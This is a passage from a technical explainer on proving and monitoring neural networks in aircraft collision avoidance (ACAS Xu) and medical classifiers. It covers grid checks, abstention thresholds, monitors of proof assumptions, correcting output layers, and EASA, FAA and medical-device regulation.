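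The study therefore shows that the guarantee is achievable, but not that the networks save memory at this scale. They might save memory at full scale. Christensen and colleagues estimate that one part of a full ACAS Xu table would have about 1.2 billion grid points, and even a list with one byte per point would exceed the flight computer's memory. They also warn that a full-scale Safety Net would be considerably larger than theirs.

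Speed is not an obstacle to combining proof with run-time checks. On a desktop processor, HCAS took about 20 microseconds per advisory and VCAS about 46, while ACAS X needs only one advisory a second. At 20 microseconds each, checking 1.2 billion points would take less than seven hours.

### What happens between the grid points?

Real aircraft are rarely exactly at a grid point. The 2026 system therefore first rounds each input to the nearest grid point, so the networks never receive an unchecked input. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* uses the same idea to make a network's behaviour fully checkable.

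Rounding can change the advisory, however. The original systems interpolate, which means that they blend the scores of the surrounding grid points. Suppose two neighbouring points have these made-up scores:

| | Clear of conflict | Weak left | Strong left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First point | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Second point | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Halfway, interpolated | 5 | 9 | 5 |

Halfway between the points, interpolation gives "weak left". Rounding gives either "clear of conflict" or "strong left", depending on which point is slightly closer. Rounding can also be coarse, because HCAS has only 41 values for the intruder's direction. If they are evenly spaced around the circle, rounding can shift the direction by up to 4.5 degrees, which moves an intruder 10,000 feet away nearly 800 feet sideways.

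The box method doesn't round inputs, and its proof covers every input in a box. But where the corners of a box have different advisories, the network is allowed to give any of them anywhere in the box. It could give "clear of conflict" at a corner where the table gives "weak left" if another corner has "clear of conflict". In the first study, this applied to the 13% of boxes that had more than one advisory. Neither kind of check implies the other, because a complete grid check would catch such an error at a corner but would prove nothing about a network that receives unrounded inputs.

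Uncertain sensors add another difficulty. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) explains that ACAS Xu has only an uncertain estimate of the intruder's position. It averages each advisory's score over the possible positions, weighted by their probability, and picks the advisory with the best average. This can be an advisory that is second best at every position. The 2026 networks were trained only to predict the best advisory at each point, so they can't supply the scores for this average.

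### Agreement with the table

A Safety Net guarantees agreement with the table under one of these two definitions. It doesn't guarantee that the aircraft won't collide, because the table depends on a model of how aircraft move, and a real intruder may move differently.

Julian and Kochenderfer proved something closer to that. Their method calculates where the two aircraft could go if one follows the network's advice, and checks whether any of those paths leads to a collision. This proof covers the whole encounter and doesn't need the network to match the table, but it depends on assumptions about how the aircraft move.

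Requiring a network to agree strictly with the table also prevents it from improving on the table. Katz and colleagues note that the networks sometimes outperformed the table because their output varies smoothly between grid points. A Safety Net would replace some of those better advisories with the table's.

Damour and colleagues treat the table as the specification because it is part of an accepted standard. But in their safety argument they raise the objection that this may not be enough, and they answer it with simulated encounters that compare the hybrid system with the original.

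Few classifiers have such a table. GRACE has one, but it lists points for each risk factor, not which patients will have a heart attack.

### Abstaining below a proved threshold

If there is no reference table, engineers can still prove the symmetric form of confidence-based global robustness before deployment. If the system then answers only when its confidence is above τ, any two answers it gives for inputs within ε of each other must agree. The run-time check only compares τ with the confidence, which the network has already computed.

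The toy risk score shows how this compares with checking each prediction. With the logistic formula given earlier, confidence is above 0.75 for scores below about 8.9 or above about 11.1. An error of up to 1 in each measurement moves the score by at most 2, which is less than the gap of 2.2 between these regions. The system can therefore abstain only when the score falls in the gap, which happens for about 21% of the square of possible inputs. The local robustness check with ε = 1 rejects 36% of the square.

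The system abstains less often because its guarantee is weaker. Suppose a patient has a recorded score of 8.5 but, because of measurement error, a true score of 10.5. The system would label the recorded score "low risk". Given the true score, the model would predict "high risk" with 62% confidence, and the system would withhold that answer. The two inputs never get conflicting answers, but the doctor is told "low risk" about a patient whom the model would label "high risk" if the measurements were correct. The local check would have rejected the "low risk" prediction, so it is the better choice if the concern is measurement error.

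The threshold also has to match the proof. For the activity-recognition network with ε = 0.01, Athavale and colleagues proved the property at τ = 0.9 but not at 0.6. An engineer relying on that proof has to discard every prediction with less than 90% confidence, however accurate they are. The system then has to abstain rather than use a fallback classifier, which could again give neighbouring inputs different classes.

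### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

A proof also covers only a stated range of inputs and conditions, and a system in operation may leave that range. A limit on a measured speed is easy to check. Other conditions, such as the size of a sensor's error, can't be observed directly.

*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) studies vehicles steered by neural networks. A verifier proves that the vehicle stays safe under assumptions about its starting state, movement and sensors. Ruchkin and colleagues estimate the probability that these assumptions hold.

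To find the assumptions, they divide the combinations of starting states and model settings into boxes and try to verify each one. The boxes that pass make up the assumption. They then split the assumption into parts that separate monitors can track, and combine the monitors' estimates into one level of confidence in the proof. If this confidence falls too low, the vehicle can switch to a backup controller or ask a person for help.

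As an invented example, suppose a proof that a car will stop in time requires accurate distance readings and working brakes. One monitor gives a 90% probability that the readings are accurate enough, and another gives an 80% probability that the brakes are. If the two are independent, the probability that both conditions hold is

0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

If the two conditions are not independent, the probability that both hold could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8. It is lowest if inadequate brakes and inaccurate readings never occur together, and highest if the readings are accurate whenever the brakes are adequate. Ruchkin and colleagues also consider a weighted average. With equal weights, this gives 0.85, which is higher than the true probability could be. An average can be well calibrated in some systems, but it is a poor choice when overconfidence is dangerous.

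The combined figure can be only as accurate as the estimates used to calculate it. A monitor is calibrated if its outputs match how often the assumption holds, so when it outputs 0.9, the assumption should hold 90% of the time. Ruchkin and colleagues add a one-sided measure, the conservative calibration error, which counts only overconfidence. If the assumption holds 80% of the time when the monitor outputs 0.9, the error there is 0.1. If it holds 95% of the time, the monitor is too cautious, but the error is zero. This treats false alarms as safe, which they aren't in every system, as shown by the drone that opened its parachute unnecessarily.

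A violated assumption also doesn't mean that the vehicle is in danger. The proof establishes that the vehicle is safe when the assumptions hold, but it doesn't cover other cases. For example, if engineers could verify the vehicle only for perfect distance readings, the monitor would raise an alarm on almost every trip, even though nearly all of those trips would end safely.

For low confidence to predict accidents, the assumptions have to cover most of the situations in which the vehicle is safe. Ruchkin and colleagues express this as a limit on the probability of staying safe after the assumptions fail:

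P(safe | assumptions violated) ≤ e₁ + e₂.

Here e₁ is an upper bound on how often real behaviour outside the engineers' model is safe, and e₂ is the same bound for behaviour that the model includes but the assumptions exclude. A more detailed model can reduce e₁ but is harder to verify. Ruchkin and colleagues started with simple models and extended them as far as the verifier allowed.

In tests on a simulated car that has to climb a hill and on an underwater vehicle, the combined monitors predicted safety violations better than the monitors for single assumptions did.

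### Correcting an unsafe output

Engineers can also build a requirement into the network, so they don't need to prove that training achieved it. Leino, Fromherz and colleagues do this with an extra layer at the end of the network. The layer resembles the concurrent verifier described earlier, but it works on the ranking of all the classes instead of only the top-ranked one.

Each requirement has a condition on the input and a condition on the ranking. One requirement for ACAS Xu is, roughly, that if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" must not rank first. If the network ranks "clear of conflict" first and "weak left" second in that situation, the layer can satisfy the requirement by swapping them, and the aircraft turns weakly left. If the ranking already meets every requirement, the layer does not change it.

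Leino, Fromherz and colleagues prove two properties of this layer:

- The output satisfies all the requirements whenever some ranking could. The network abstains only where the requirements contradict each other.
- The network's first choice stays first whenever at least one permitted ranking allows it.

As with the concurrent verifier, accuracy can fall only where the requirements forbid the correct class. The first property holds whatever the network has learned, so it still holds after retraining. With a Safety Net, by contrast, engineers have to compare a retrained network with the table again.

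The layer added between 0.26 and 0.82 milliseconds in tests on three datasets, and its running time doesn't depend on the size of the network. Finding a permitted ranking is NP-complete in general, so a complicated set of requirements could take much longer. Leino, Fromherz and colleagues expect this to be rare in practice.

The correcting layer enforces bad requirements as reliably as good ones. It can express nine of the ten ACAS Xu properties that Katz and colleagues wrote, including the mistaken one about a distant, slower aircraft. Reluplex exposed that mistake by finding counterexamples, but the layer would have changed the rankings in flight, and people might not have noticed the mistake.

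Most requirements of this kind also leave much of the network's behavior unspecified. Forbidding "clear of conflict" doesn't determine whether the aircraft should turn left or right, so that choice still depends on what the network has learned.

### What regulators ask for

Aviation regulators want evidence both before approval and in operation, but their rules for machine learning are still unfinished. The European agency EASA published its current guidance, Issue 02 of a concept paper, in March 2024. As Christensen and colleagues summarise it, developers should do the following before deployment:

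- give a numerical limit on how much worse the model may perform on new data;
- verify both the trained model and the version installed in the aircraft against their requirements;
- show that the model is stable and robust throughout its operational design domain, including unusual cases.

According to the guidance Valentin and colleagues reviewed, a system in operation should monitor the model's input, output, and internal representation of the situation.

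Christensen and colleagues argue that a Safety Net meets the first of the design-time objectives with a limit of zero, because they have tested every case. However, their tests cover every case only for the rounded inputs, and the mapping to EASA's objectives is their own assessment, not an approval.

EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 in June and took comments on it until August 12. The draft adds systems that operate with little or no human involvement. It also splits the objective on new data into a limit derived before the model is tested and one established afterwards. Christensen and colleagues claim only the second for Safety Nets, because theoretical limits remain too loose for large networks.

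In November 2025, EASA also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add these specifications to the rules for each area of aviation.

A September 2026 paper by EASA advises other authorities to ask applicants for the intended function, the limits of operation, the sources of data and the evidence of validation. It also says applicants should be able to detect falling performance, changes in the data, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment. The paper links the two stages for AI tools that aviation organisations use in their work. A tool may need no qualification of its own if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs, but if people rely on unchecked outputs, it needs qualification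 in proportion to the risk.

The industry standard for machine learning is late. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. The committee's slides from August 2025, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave June 2026 as the target for publishing the standard. The working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft and gives a target of December 31, 2026. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* already sets out how a developer might argue that ACAS Xu networks comply with the future standard.

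The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024 that separates models frozen before deployment from models that continue to learn in service. The proofs and grid checks described above suit only frozen models, since any change to the network invalidates them. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's library, still describes uncertainty about how to certify airborne AI systems with confidence.

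Medical software comes under different laws. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to support a device's safety and performance with clinical evidence before they sell it, and to keep collecting evidence while it is in use. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a plan for future changes along with the device. The manufacturer can then update a model within that plan without a new application. Neither system generally requires a formal proof covering every patient or a robustness check on each prediction.
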